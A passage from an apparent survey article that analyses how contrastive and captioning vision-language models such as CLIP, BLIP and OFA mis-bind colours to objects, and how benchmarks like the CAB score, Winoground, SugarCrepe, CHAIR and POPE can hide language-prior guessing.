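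In the second step, an attribute shifts an object's vector slightly in the direction of the attribute's own text vector. For a small δ and a weight p,

image(red car) = (1 − δ) · image(car) + p · text(red)

Kang and colleagues choose unrelated objects and attributes, such as cars and balls in red and black. The weight p is then the same for a red car and a red ball. Adding the two objects' vectors therefore gives the same result for a red car with a black ball as for a black car with a red ball.

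The conclusion depends on the shift having the same direction for every object, which Kang and colleagues call a "strong assumption". They show that adding random noise to the shift makes no difference. But the shift could vary systematically, with red moving a car's vector in one direction and a ball's in another. The two pictures would then have different vectors, and the success of Koishigarina and colleagues' classifiers implies that CLIP's image vectors do differ in some such way.

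Kang and colleagues hold that re-projecting CLIP's vectors can't solve the problem, but Koishigarina and colleagues improved CLIP's binding by applying a single linear transformation to the text vectors. The proof therefore seems to cover spaces built by simple addition, not every space of unit vectors. It also does little to explain the lemon example, because CLIP's answers are simply no better than chance when objects have no typical colour.

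The number of dimensions also limits which scores the vectors can produce, even without these assumptions. If the vectors have d dimensions, the table of dot products between N images and N texts has a rank of at most d, meaning at most d independent rows. Adding a constant to every score can raise the rank by one. Uesaka and colleagues point out that the table of ideal PMI scores may have a higher rank, in which case the vectors can't reproduce it exactly. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), a survey of multimodal learning, still counts this among the main theoretical results on CLIP.

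Inexact scores need not lead to wrong answers, however. If any number of image vectors are at different points on a circle, and each caption has the same vector as its image, then every image is most similar to its own caption, although d is only 2. Uesaka and colleagues replaced each single vector with a weighted set of vectors, which removes the limit in theory. They did not test binding, but average accuracy on 13 image classification benchmarks, using a linear classifier trained on the image features, rose from 67.0% to 69.0% for models trained on 3 million pairs, and from 77.9% to 79.1% for models trained on 12 million.

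In *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) prove that some text encoders reach the same optimum of the contrastive objective as a correct encoder, yet can't distinguish a caption from the same caption with two words swapped. They assume unlimited training pairs and smooth, invertible functions that generate both images and texts from shared hidden content. They also treat words as points in a continuous space.

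The theorem shows that such encoders exist, but not that training produces them. CLIP's text encoder apparently isn't one, since Koishigarina and colleagues could read the correct colour of each object from its text vectors every time. The weaker claim that contrastive training doesn't guarantee binding remains plausible.

### What does predicting the next word reward?

For the caption "the lemon is yellow", the captioning loss includes a term for "yellow" given the image and the words "the lemon is". The model divides its probability among all the words it knows, so any probability it gives to "purple" leaves less for "yellow" and raises the loss. Captioning therefore compares "yellow" with "purple" for every such caption, while contrastive training makes that comparison only if the batch happens to contain a text about purple lemons.

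The captioning model can also use the word "lemon" to focus on the lemon in the image through cross-attention. Many captions put the colour first, as in "a yellow lemon", but binding colours to objects still helps because the model has to name the yellow object after "a yellow", and "eggplant" would be wrong.

In both cases, however, the model can also guess from the words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that captions beginning "the lemon is" continue with "yellow" 90% of the time and "green" 10%. A model that gives five colours equal probability has an average loss of 1.61 on this word. It can reduce the loss to 0.33 by learning the two frequencies from text alone. Using the image can then reduce the loss by at most another 0.33.

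If cars come in five equally common colours, the words "the car is" don't help the model predict which colour comes next, and using the image can remove the entire loss of 1.61 nats. Captioning therefore rewards using the image most when an object's colour is hard to guess from the text, and least for fruit, whose colour is easier to guess.

Chung and Yu (2023), in *VLIS*, separate the two sources of information for each word:

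log P(tₖ | t₁, …, tₖ₋₁, I) = log P(tₖ | t₁, …, tₖ₋₁) + PMI(tₖ, I | t₁, …, tₖ₋₁)

The first term on the right comes from the earlier words, and the second is what the image adds. Training fits only their sum, so the model's implied text-only probabilities can differ from the real frequencies. The errors of actual captioning models may therefore follow the prior less closely than those of a perfect model. Chung and Yu show cases in which models contradicted common knowledge because a picture misled them, while a text-only language model answered correctly.

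### Which errors should each kind of model make?

The two accounts lead to different predictions for a question about the colour of the lemon:

| Picture | Contrastive dual encoder | Captioning model with cross-attention |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow lemon, purple eggplant | Purple | Yellow |
| Red lemon, green eggplant | Red or green, about equally often | Red; when wrong, more often yellow than green |
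| Green lemon alone, clearly visible | Green | Green |
| Green lemon alone, hard to see | Green, if its score is close to the ideal ratio | Yellow |

The last prediction for the contrastive model is the least certain. If CLIP's vector for "lemon" already points towards yellow, that association could also outweigh a faint green in the image, even though the ideal score contains no language prior.

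The predicted colour swaps come from weak training signals and from comparing one vector with another, while the predicted bias towards typical colours comes from the captioning loss. A contrastively trained model with cross-attention might therefore match colours to objects better without acquiring that bias.

Fruit in its natural colours is a poor test of whether a captioning model binds colours to objects, because "yellow" is both the lemon's colour in the picture and the best guess from the word "lemon". If the picture instead shows a red lemon beside a green eggplant, "red" is correct, "green" is a failure of binding, and "yellow" is a guess from the word alone.

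## How are these errors measured, and what can the scores hide?

Researchers can distinguish a binding failure from a guess based on the words alone only if they record which wrong answer a model gives. Most published scores combine several kinds of answer into one number, and a model can pass some tests without using the image.

### The CAB score

Yamada and colleagues summarise their two-fruit test as follows:

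CAB score = (swapped-answer rate − two-object accuracy + 1) / 2

An answer that names neither object's colour, such as "red" for a yellow lemon beside a purple eggplant, counts towards neither rate. The score ranges from 0 for a model that is always right to 1 for a model that always swaps the colours. CLIP scores (0.932 − 0.011 + 1) / 2 = 0.961.

A score of 0.5 means only that the model names the two objects' colours equally often. Very different models can get it, as these idealised cases show:

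| Idealised model | Correct | Swapped | Neither | CAB score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees both colours, guesses which belongs to the object | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Guesses among all five colours | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Blind, always gives the typical colour; natural colours | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same blind model; unnatural colours | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The blind model in the third row gets a perfect score, so a low score on natural colours, such as OFA's 0.111, can reflect a language prior instead of good binding. On unnatural colours, the blind model's accuracy drops to zero, but its CAB score rises only to 0.5, the same as for random guessing, so only the accuracy reveals its reliance on the prior.

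The CAB score can improve even when a model answers fewer questions correctly. Yamada and colleagues added a transformer on top of CLIP and trained it on VQA-v2, leaving CLIP frozen. On fruit in unnatural colours, the share of correct answers fell from 0.436 to 0.216, but the swapped-answer rate fell further, from 0.517 to 0.077. The CAB score would therefore improve from 0.54 to 0.43 (lower is better). The new model named neither object's colour in 71% of cases.

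The team's explanation is that fine-tuning taught the model which colours objects usually have. That can't be the full explanation, because the model still named neither colour 55% of the time when objects had their natural colours and such guesses would have been right.

Small differences between scores also mean little. If each of the 494 images supplied one question, a score near 0.5 would have a margin of error of about 0.04.

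### Two images and the same words

Other tests use whole captions. In *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), each of the 400 examples has two images and two captions made of the same words. One pair is "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants", which a list of concepts can't distinguish.

The model gives a score s(C,I) to each of the four combinations of caption and image. The benchmark then awards three marks:

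- The text score requires the model to prefer the right caption for both images. Random scores achieve this 25% of the time.
- The image score requires it to prefer the right image for both captions, which also has a 25% chance.
- The group score requires all of these choices to be right. Both true pairs must then score higher than both false ones, which is the case in 4 of the 24 possible orderings, or 16.7%.

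A model that ignores the image always ranks the same caption higher, so it is right for one image and wrong for the other, and its text score is zero. A score below chance therefore does not necessarily mean that a model systematically mismatches captions and images. CLIP's text score was 30.75%, its image score 10.5% and its group score 8%, compared with a group score of 85.5% for people. Its low image score suggests that it often ranked the same image higher for both captions.

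Winoground also tests skills other than binding. One caption, "it starts with Z and ends with A", describes a picture of a zebra. According to *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023), an earlier analysis found that 19.5% of the examples require complex reasoning and 12.5% contain unusual text.

Twenty-six examples are easy because the swap changes both objects and relations, often by changing what the words mean, as in "presenting the watch" and "watching the present". CLIP's text score on these was 81%, slightly above the human score of 77%.

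### Wrong captions that give themselves away

Winoground is small because experts wrote it by hand. Yuksekgonul and colleagues generated a much larger test, ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), which includes the item about the crouched cat and the open door. It has 28,748 items on attributes and 23,937 on relations, with two captions each. In two further tasks, the model has to pick the human-written caption from five options, four of which are the same caption with its words reordered. For "remarkable scene with a blue ball behind a green chair", one wrong option is "scene with remarkable a ball blue a green behind chair".

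A model can often reject the wrong caption in these tests without seeing the image. Lin and colleagues gave only the captions to OPT, a language model, and it chose correctly 98.6% of the time on reordered Flickr30k captions and 79.8% on attributes. CLIP, which also had the images, scored 60% and 62%. When Tschannen and colleagues removed a captioning model's image input, it did about as well as OPT.

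A high ARO score for a captioning model may therefore show only that the model assigns higher probability to well-formed sentences. Lin and colleagues tested this with BLIP's captioning head, which scored 99.5% on the Flickr30k task. They estimated the language prior, or how likely each caption is regardless of the image, by giving BLIP images of random noise. When they divided each caption's likelihood by this prior, accuracy fell to 44.5%, between the 41.7% of BLIP's contrastive head and the 51.3% of its matching head. The captioning head's large lead on this task clearly depended on the prior, although the division may overcorrect because it can overrate rare texts such as garbled sentences.

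Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, found the same weakness across earlier benchmarks: on nine of ten tasks, a blind model beat the best of 17 CLIP models. They built a replacement from COCO images and captions in three steps:

1. ChatGPT rewrote each caption into a wrong one that was still fluent and plausible.
2. People removed rewrites that happened to fit the image.
3. Two text-only models, one for plausibility and one for grammar, scored the right and wrong captions. The team then balanced the data, so that for every pair in which the right caption scored higher by some amount, there was one in which the wrong caption did.

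After the third step, those two blind models score about 50%, which is chance. One resulting item contrasts "Man swinging tennis racket while group of people watches" with a version in which the group swings the racket and the man watches.

But only 912 of SugarCrepe's 7,512 items swap concepts in this way. In 3,846 items the wrong caption replaces a concept, and in 2,754 it adds one, such as a robot toy beside the teddy bear. A model can solve many of these by noticing that something in the caption is missing from the picture, so SugarCrepe's overall average is a weak measure of binding.

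Some models also score above chance without seeing the images. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) trained captioning models and tested them without images. The models averaged 79%, or 82% after fine-tuning on COCO captions, compared with 72.9% for CLIP with images. Even on swapped attributes, a captioner trained only on text scored 76.7%, compared with 64.0% for CLIP.

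The balancing removed only the cues that the two filtering models could detect. On items with an added object, one filtering model was right 46% of the time, but a model from the same family reached 97%. Caption length is one remaining cue, because adding an object makes the wrong caption longer. The language model LLaMA-13B chose correctly on 92% of these items when Udandarao and colleagues used the total probability of each caption, but on only 16% when they averaged over the tokens. Results for captioning heads can therefore depend heavily on how researchers correct for length.

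### Objects that are not there

Choosing between captions doesn't show what a model would write on its own. For that, researchers commonly use CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018). It has two versions:

CHAIRᵢ = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions mentioning an absent object / all captions

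In one example, a model wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but the image had no bench. One of the three objects mentioned is absent, so CHAIRᵢ is 0.33 for this caption and CHAIRₛ is 1.

CHAIR counts an object as present if it appears in either COCO's object labels or the human captions. A list of synonyms maps words to COCO's 80 object categories. Dai, Liu and colleagues, who applied CHAIR to BLIP and OFA in *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022), explain that without the list, "dog" would count as an error where the human caption has "puppy".

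CHAIR ignores attributes and everything outside those 80 categories, which include neither lemons nor eggplants. A caption about a purple banana would pass if there was a banana in the picture. CHAIR also doesn't show why a model named an absent object. The model may have misread a shape, or it may have added a fork because the caption already mentioned a plate. Rohrbach and colleagues therefore also checked how highly a language model without access to the image ranked the absent object as the next word.

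CHAIR scores also depend on the instructions, because instructions affect caption length and longer captions leave more room for error. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested LLaVA, an open model that connects CLIP's image encoder to a language model. When asked for "a short caption", LLaVA wrote 64 words on average, and 32.7% of its captions mentioned an absent object. When asked for "a brief description", it wrote 91 words on average, and the share rose to 62.7%.

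To avoid this problem, Li and colleagues created POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which consists of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the questions are about objects that are present. The absent objects come from one of three sources:

- random choice;
- the objects most common in the whole dataset ("popular");
- the objects that most often appear together with those in the picture ("adversarial").

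If an image shows a dining table without chairs, an adversarial question might ask whether there is a chair. A model that does well on random questions but badly on adversarial ones probably relies on which objects usually appear together. The gap between the two scores is better evidence of false associations than either score alone.

POPE's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, can hide a bias toward answering "yes". A model that always answers "yes" has an F1 of 66.7% but an accuracy of only 50%. In the original test, LLaVA answered "yes" to 95% of the random questions. Its F1 was 68.7%, only two points higher than that of a model that always says "yes", and its accuracy was 54%.

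Some apparent errors are also correct answers marked wrong because of mistakes in the labels. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected the COCO labels behind the questions, which noticeably changed the ranking of models. The effect can be large for a strong model. *SpecLook* (2026), which presents a faster method for visual question answering, examined 234 answers that the original labels marked wrong. Under the corrected labels, 137 were right, 41 were excluded as ambiguous, and 56 were still wrong.

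POPE and CHAIR cover only the presence of objects. *What Makes "Good" Distractors for Object Hallucination Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models?* (2025) lists two extensions of POPE, R-Bench and H-POPE, that cover relations and attributes. No single measure has become standard, according to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), and researchers usually report CHAIR and POPE together.

### When the background changes the score

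Photographs cause another problem because the feature being tested rarely varies alone. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2025) examined four datasets that researchers use to measure whether models associate traits and jobs with women or men. Men and women in these photographs tend to appear with different objects and in different places. A simple classifier given only a list of the objects in the picture predicted the person's gender label correctly 71% to 81% of the time, depending on the dataset.

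The team then blacked out some objects or blurred the background, leaving the person visible, and measured gender bias again. Weak blurring shifted the scores by up to 175% for generative models and 43% for CLIP variants. Blacking out 10% of the objects shifted them by at most 49% for generative models and 22% for CLIP variants. Changes in lighting, which is only weakly related to gender in most of the datasets, usually had little effect, so the shifts are not simply a reaction to any edit.

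Hirota and colleagues tested the two model families differently, so these figures do not show that generative models are four times as sensitive. They asked generative models questions such as "Is this person selfish?" and subtracted the share of "yes" answers for women from the share for men. For CLIP, they retrieved 1,000 images for prompts such as "A photo of a doctor" and took the logarithm of how overrepresented the more frequent gender was.

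The percentages are also relative to the original score, which can be tiny. In an invented example, a model answers "yes" 0.8 percentage points more often for men before blurring and 0.6 points more often for women afterward. The score has changed by 175%, but by only 1.4 percentage points. Even so, such changes can affect which model looks best. On one dataset, Qwen2-VL went from the least biased generative model to the second most biased when Hirota and colleagues masked objects. They recommend publishing a model's sensitivity to such image edits beside its bias score.

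### Which measures suit both kinds of model?

A fair comparison tests both model families on the same items and prevents a captioning model from benefiting from its language prior. Winoground's image score does both. It compares two images for one caption, so the caption's prior probability, P(T), and its length are the same for both images and cancel out. Lin and colleagues' results with LLaVA-1.5 confirm this, where dividing by the prior raised the model's text score from 36.3% to 44.3% but left its image score at 37.0%. The prior still affects the group score, which includes the text score.

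The two-fruit test is also fair if the colours are unnatural and researchers report correct, swapped and other answers separately. A captioning model that relies on its prior will then answer incorrectly, for example by calling a red lemon "yellow". ARO and SugarCrepe scores are usable only alongside the score of a model that can't see the images, and only the items with swapped concepts are relevant to binding.

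CHAIR can't evaluate CLIP because CLIP doesn't write captions. POPE would require CLIP to choose between sentences such as "there is a chair" and "there is no chair", but CLIP largely ignores negation.

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses or confuses | Fair between the families? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAB score | Preference for the other object's colour | Answers with neither colour; typical-colour guesses on natural fruit | With unnatural colours and separate rates |
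| Winoground | Failure to match word order to images | Mixes binding with reasoning and unusual language; only 400 examples | Image score |
| ARO | Preference for swapped or reordered captions | Blind models can reject many wrong captions | Only beside a blind result |
| SugarCrepe | Failure to notice replaced, added or swapped concepts | Length and wording cues; few swaps | Swapped items only, beside a blind result |
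| CHAIR | Absent objects in generated captions | Attributes; objects outside its list; effect of caption length | No |
| POPE | False "yes" answers about absent objects | Attributes; bias towards "yes" if only F1 is given; label errors | No |
| Gender-bias scores | Different treatment of images of women and men | Effects of objects and backgrounds | Not with a different metric for each family |

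## How do CLIP, BLIP, BLIP-2 and OFA compare?

After measuring CLIP, Yamada and colleagues ran the two-fruit test on BLIP, BLIP-2 and OFA, with every fruit in its natural colour. They scored each head of BLIP and BLIP-2 separately, which gave nine results in all.

| Model and head | Two-object accuracy | Swapped-answer rate | Neither colour | Single-object accuracy | CAB score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
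| CLIP | 0.011 | 0.932 | 0.057 | 0.929 | 0.961 |
| BLIP, contrastive | 0.086 | 0.879 | 0.035 | 0.846 | 0.896 |
| BLIP, matching | 0.123 | 0.841 | 0.036 | 0.925 | 0.859 |
| BLIP-2, contrastive | 0.138 | 0.840 | 0.022 | 0.844 | 0.851 |
| BLIP-2, matching | 0.330 | 0.627 | 0.043 | 0.925 | 0.648 |
| BLIP-2, captioning | 0.359 | 0.558 | 0.083 | 0.775 | 0.599 |
| BLIP, captioning | 0.438 | 0.471 | 0.091 | 0.862 | 0.516 |
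| BLIP-2 with FlanT5 | 0.604 | 0.377 | 0.019 | 0.984 | 0.386 |
| OFA | 0.855 | 0.078 | 0.067 | 0.879 | 0.111 |

The "neither colour" column is one minus the sum of the first two rates. It never exceeds 0.091, so every model named a colour that was in the picture at least 90% of the time, but the models differed in which object's colour they named.

BLIP-2 has two rows for generated text. The captioning row apparently refers to the Q-Former's own captioning head from the first stage of training. The FlanT5 row is for the complete system, in which the large language model generates the text.

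Yamada and colleagues conclude that contrastive training is associated with a strong bias, that the bias persists when a model also trains on a captioning loss, and that a model trained only on an autoregressive loss shows little or no bias. The table supports the first two conclusions fairly well, but the third depends on a single row.

### Three heads on one model

In both BLIP and BLIP-2, the contrastive head has the highest CAB score, followed by the matching head and then the captioning head. These comparisons are more informative than comparing CLIP with OFA, because the heads of one model share an image encoder and training images.

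The team suggests that matching heads do better than contrastive ones because cross-attention lets them process image and text together. The two heads differ by 0.203 in BLIP-2, which fits this explanation. In BLIP they differ by only 0.037, which could be due to chance in a test of this size.

BLIP's captioning head scores 0.343 lower than its matching head. Cross-attention can't explain the difference, because Li and colleagues built both heads with the same cross-attention layers. Only the self-attention layers differ. In the matching head, each word can attend to the whole sentence, while in the captioning head it can attend only to itself and earlier words.

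This may affect the lemon result. The matching head scores a complete sentence, and "the color of the lemon is purple" mentions more of what is in the picture than the true sentence does. The captioning head has already processed "lemon" when it reaches the colour, and only ranks possible next words. The language prior also affects this ranking and makes "yellow" more likely.

All three losses trained the layers that BLIP's heads share, so the results for each head may not show what its loss would do alone. A BLIP trained with only the captioning loss might do better than BLIP's captioning head, and one trained with only the contrastive loss might do worse than BLIP's contrastive head.

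Li and colleagues describe BLIP-2's contrastive head as comparing the text with each of the Q-Former's 32 output vectors and keeping the highest similarity, instead of using a single vector for the whole image. One of those vectors could therefore represent the lemon alone and match "yellow lemon" best. But the head still swapped the colours 84% of the time, so having several image vectors is not enough to prevent the error if training doesn't make them represent separate objects.

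### Captioning heads also swap colours

BLIP's captioning head gave the right colour 43.8% of the time and the other fruit's colour 47.1%, a difference smaller than the sampling error. Its accuracy is much higher than CLIP's, but a model that detected both colours and guessed between them would do as well.

The near tie could also result from two opposing biases. If the head has learned that lemons are usually yellow, this language prior pushes it towards the right answer, while concept association pushes it towards purple. On natural fruit, the two could cancel out and produce scores that look like guessing.

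Swapped answers are stronger evidence of a false association when they come from a captioning head, because they go against the prior. BLIP-2's captioning head gave the other fruit's colour in 55.8% of cases and the right one in 35.9%. That gap is too large to be chance, so the head is biased towards the wrong colour, as CLIP is, though much more weakly.

The FlanT5 version of BLIP-2 named the colour of a single fruit correctly 98.4% of the time, the best result of the nine models. But when the picture showed two fruits, it gave the other fruit's colour in more than a third of cases, even though its language model must have learned from text that lemons are yellow.

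BLIP-2 has lower CAB scores than BLIP for the contrastive heads (0.851 against 0.896) and the matching heads (0.648 against 0.859), but a higher score for the captioning heads (0.599 against 0.516). The captioning result contradicts Yamada and colleagues' statement that BLIP-2's heads score lower than their counterparts in BLIP, which they credit to the large language model. The paper gives the swapped-answer rate of BLIP-2's captioning head as 0.483 in the text and 0.558 in the table. Only the table's figure produces the published score of 0.599, but the text's figure would give 0.562, which is still higher than BLIP's score.

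It is also doubtful that the language model deserves credit, because the contrastive and matching heads are trained in the first stage and the language model is added only in the second. The language model could have influenced those heads only if the team used Q-Former weights saved after the second stage.

A difference in the image encoders might explain why BLIP's captioning head does better. BLIP's captioning loss trained its image encoder as well as its text layers, which favored retaining the details needed for captioning. BLIP-2's encoder stayed frozen after contrastive pretraining.

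Small differences in score near the top of the table mean little, because the nine tested versions of CLIP ranged from 0.860 to 0.961, and BLIP's contrastive head falls within that range.

### Winoground, head by head

Yamada and colleagues also compared the CAB scores with scores on Winoground, where each test item has two images and two captions made of the same words. They used only the contrastive and matching heads, which suit a matching task better.

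| Head | CAB score | Winoground group score |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.961 | 7.2% |
| BLIP, contrastive | 0.896 | 8.0% |
| BLIP-2, contrastive | 0.851 | 8.5% |
| BLIP, matching | 0.859 | 20.6% |
| BLIP-2, matching | 0.648 | 23.5% |
| Chance | 0.5 | 16.7% |

The team reads this as a rough trend in which Winoground scores rise as the bias falls. Among the contrastive heads, the rise is from 29 to 32 to 34 solved examples out of 400, which is too small to be evidence of a trend. The type of head matters far more than the bias. BLIP's matching head and BLIP-2's contrastive head have almost the same CAB score, but the matching head solves more than twice as many examples.

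Lin and colleagues found that BLIP's captioning head had a text score of 27.5%, against 35.5% for the matching head. Dividing by the language prior raised the captioning head's score to 33.7%. On the image score, which the prior doesn't affect, the captioning head scored higher, at 21.5% against 15.8%. Random scoring would give 25% on both measures, so neither head does well.

The two teams must have tested different versions of BLIP, so their figures can't go into one ranking. A matching head with an image score of 15.8% can't have a group score of 20.6%, because a model has to pass the image test to pass the group test.

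For OFA there are results from Chung, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *MASS*, a paper about removing the language prior from image-text scores. They scored the large version of OFA in two ways, by its "Yes" or "No" to each caption and by the average likelihood of the caption's words:

| OFA-large on Winoground | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" or "No" | 26.4% | 16.5% | 9.5% |
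| Caption likelihood | 26.8% | 29.8% | 15.8% |
| Caption likelihood with the prior removed | 32.0% | 31.5% | 20.3% |
| Chance | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |

The model with by far the best CAB score therefore performs at about chance level on Winoground. This is weak evidence against its ability to bind colours, since many Winoground examples require other skills. But a model that was generally good at tracking what belongs to what should have scored higher than 15.8%.

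Changing only the scoring method raised OFA's image score from 16.5% to 29.8%. When OFA answered with "Yes" or "No", it scored much like CLIP, whose group score in the same comparison was 8.0%. The way Yamada and colleagues obtained OFA's colour answers could therefore have affected its CAB score considerably.

### When the caption names both objects

The results for matching heads are different on *ColorSwap* (Burapacheep, Gaur and colleagues, 2024), a test devoted to colour. Each of its 1,000 examples follows Winoground's format, with two images and two captions that differ only in which object has which colour. On its main score for matching models, CLIP reached 12%, SigLIP (another contrastive model) 30%, and BLIP's matching head 87%.

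That seems to contradict the fruit test, where BLIP's matching head gave the right colour 12% of the time. The two tests may have used different versions of BLIP, but the difference in captions probably matters more. Both ColorSwap captions for a picture name both objects and both colours, so they differ only in which colour goes with which object. In the fruit test, "The color of the lemon is purple" names only the lemon, but the word "purple" also matches the eggplant in the picture.

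If that is right, a high CAB score doesn't show that a head is unable to bind. BLIP's matching head may be able to identify which object has which colour and still score the sentence that covers more of the picture higher. The result also shows that a model can match colours to objects without generating text.

Burapacheep and colleagues scored two text-generating models with a separate measure, on which GPT-4V reached 72% and LLaVA 42%. These scores show that in early 2024 models that answered by predicting the next word still often mixed up colours. Because the measures differ, we can't conclude from them that BLIP is better than GPT-4V.

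### Does OFA bind colours or guess them?

OFA gave the right colour in 85.5% of cases with two fruits and in 87.9% with one, which suggests that the second fruit had little effect on its accuracy. However, only the two-fruit question named the fruit, and the usual colour can be guessed from the name.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Imagine a model that cannot bind colours to objects at all:

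- On 77.7% of questions, it gives the typical colour of the named fruit.
- On 15.6%, it picks at random between the two colours in the picture.
- On the remaining 6.7%, it names some other colour.

On natural fruit, this model would be right 77.7% + 7.8% = 85.5% of the time and would swap the colours 7.8% of the time, which exactly matches OFA's results. On fruit in unnatural colours, it would be right only 7.8% of the time.

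Yamada and colleagues published results on unnatural colours only for CLIP and models built on it, so their data can't rule this out. Chung and colleagues come closest to testing it. They took 723 grey images of 20 kinds of fruit and vegetable from the same collection, and compared the likelihoods OFA gave to sentences such as "The tomato is gray" and "The tomato is red". For a third of the kinds, OFA on average gave the sentence with the natural colour a higher likelihood.

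They then subtracted the likelihood that OFA gave each word when a black image replaced the photograph. This removed the preference for the natural colour for all kinds but one. OFA had evidently detected the grey, but its language prior outweighed the visual evidence.

OFA relies on typical colours even when the image clearly shows a single fruit. But its answers followed the image for two thirds of the kinds of fruit, so my extreme example probably doesn't describe it. Grey pictures are also an awkward test, because someone describing a black-and-white photograph might reasonably call the tomato red.

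Even if OFA does bind colours well, its extra training on questions and image regions may explain this, rather than its loss. Wang and colleagues drew the question-answer samples from three datasets, including VQA-v2, the source of the colour questions on which CLIP did badly. They used small regions for the region tasks to teach the model fine-grained links between words and parts of the image.

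OFA also differs in architecture. Its encoder receives the picture and the question together, so the word "lemon" can affect how it processes the image patches. BLIP and BLIP-2 encode the picture before using any text.

Results from another of Yamada and colleagues' models suggest that such training matters. The model joined CLIP's image encoder to a transformer that processes image and text together, and chose from 3,129 fixed answers. After training on VQA-v2 alone, it was right about 30.8% of the fruit in unnatural colours. A version first trained on 9.18 million image-text pairs, many of them questions and answers, was right about 57.4% and swapped the colours in only 10.5% of cases. This gives it a CAB score of 0.27, even though it does not generate answers autoregressively.

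Running OFA on a red lemon beside a green eggplant would separate the main explanations for its 85.5%:

| If OFA | Expected answer for the red lemon |
|---|---|
| binds colours to objects | Red, about as often as it was right on natural fruit |
| answers from the fruit's name | Yellow |
| detects both colours and picks the one that suits the fruit | Red or green, about equally often |

Running the same test on BLIP's captioning head would show whether its near tie comes from guessing or from two biases that cancel out. A good result for OFA would not show whether the loss, the extra tasks or the architecture was responsible. Separating their effects requires training runs that differ in only one respect.

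### Later CAB measurements

No one appears to have published that test for OFA, or a CAB score for any newer captioning-style model. The only later scores for a generative model come from Fathi and colleagues, who tested Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator. To use it as a classifier, they added noise to a picture, measured how well the model could predict the noise when guided by each candidate text, and chose the text with the smallest error. They compared Stable Diffusion 2 with an OpenCLIP model that has the same text encoder.

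| Model and colours | Two-object accuracy | Swapped-answer rate | CAB score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, natural | 0.112 | 0.867 | 0.878 |
| Stable Diffusion 2, natural | 0.212 | 0.640 | 0.714 |
| OpenCLIP, unnatural | 0.619 | 0.361 | 0.371 |
| Stable Diffusion 2, unnatural | 0.615 | 0.339 | 0.362 |

Stable Diffusion learns how probable an image is given a text, the reverse of captioning, so common texts have no advantage. It also uses cross-attention. Despite both properties, it swapped the colours of natural fruit in 64% of cases, and its attention maps suggest this happened because it matched words to the wrong objects. With the text "a purple carrot", attention for the word "carrot" fell mainly on the eggplant in the image.

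Fathi and colleagues also report that the diffusion model was right more often than OpenCLIP in every category they tested. This is inconsistent with their results for materials, where the diffusion model was right 7.9% of the time and OpenCLIP 25.9%. The diffusion model still had a lower CAB score for materials because it swapped the two objects' materials less often and mostly named a material that belonged to neither.

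The diffusion model's CAB score on natural fruit ranged from 0.605 to 0.820 across 12 wordings of the text, and the sentence that Yamada and colleagues used gave 0.780. That range is more than twice the gap between the captioning heads of BLIP and BLIP-2. CLIP's bias was fairly stable when the wording changed, but nobody has shown the same for captioning heads, so the captioning heads' ranking in the table could depend on the sentence used.

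## What false associations do captioning models make?

OFA's answer for a red lemon is unknown, but researchers have tested many newer models on pictures that show something atypical, usually with one object of interest rather than two. Nearly all of these models answer by predicting the next word.

### Typical answers to unusual pictures

*Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) had models complete a statement about each picture from WHOOPS, a collection of synthetic images that defy common sense, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. The study included a picture in a model's results only if the model gave the typical answer when it received no image.

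When given the image, GPT-6.1 Sol gave the answer that the image supported in 90.1% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 92.0% and Gemini 4 Argon in 95.1%. Eleven smaller open models did so in 64% to 82% of cases. The test differed slightly between the two groups. Vankadaru and DuTell compared the likelihoods that the open models assigned to the two answers, but used free-form replies from the other three models and excluded the 10% to 12% that matched neither answer.

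To test whether the typical answer wins more often when the visual evidence is weak and the language prior strong, Vankadaru and DuTell blurred the pictures or added noise. They measured the prior by how strongly a model preferred the typical answer without an image, and fitted this equation:

log [ p / (1 − p) ] = a · log τ − b · π + c

p is the probability that the model gives the picture's answer, τ is the clarity of the picture and π is the strength of the prior. Both weights, a and b, were positive for all eleven open models, and for ten of them the margins of error excluded zero. Heavy blur lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's score from 90.1% to 76.1%, and Gemini 4 Argon's from 95.1% to 90.8%.

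However, clarity and prior strength predict individual answers poorly. Given one picture that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the fitted equation would rank them correctly only 60% to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The prior pushes answers in the expected direction, but most of the variation between pictures has other causes.

### Why are counts harder than colours?

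Models do much worse when they have to count. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) changed one detail in pictures of familiar things, such as the number of stripes in the Adidas logo or the number of legs on a chicken. Five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, averaged 17% accuracy on the altered pictures. In 76% of cases they gave the answer that would normally be right.

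The 17% figure overstates the models' accuracy because it includes yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, on which they scored 51%, about the level of guessing. The average for the other six kinds of picture is 11%, and for animals with an extra leg it is 2%. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-5 on another set of altered pictures. GPT-5 counted correctly in 15.1% of them and gave the typical number in 84.5%, although it was right about 93.2% of the unaltered pictures.

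A model could score high on unaltered pictures without counting, by answering "two" for every chicken. The low scores on altered pictures could therefore mean either that the models can't count the legs or that they can, but the typical answer overrides the visual information.

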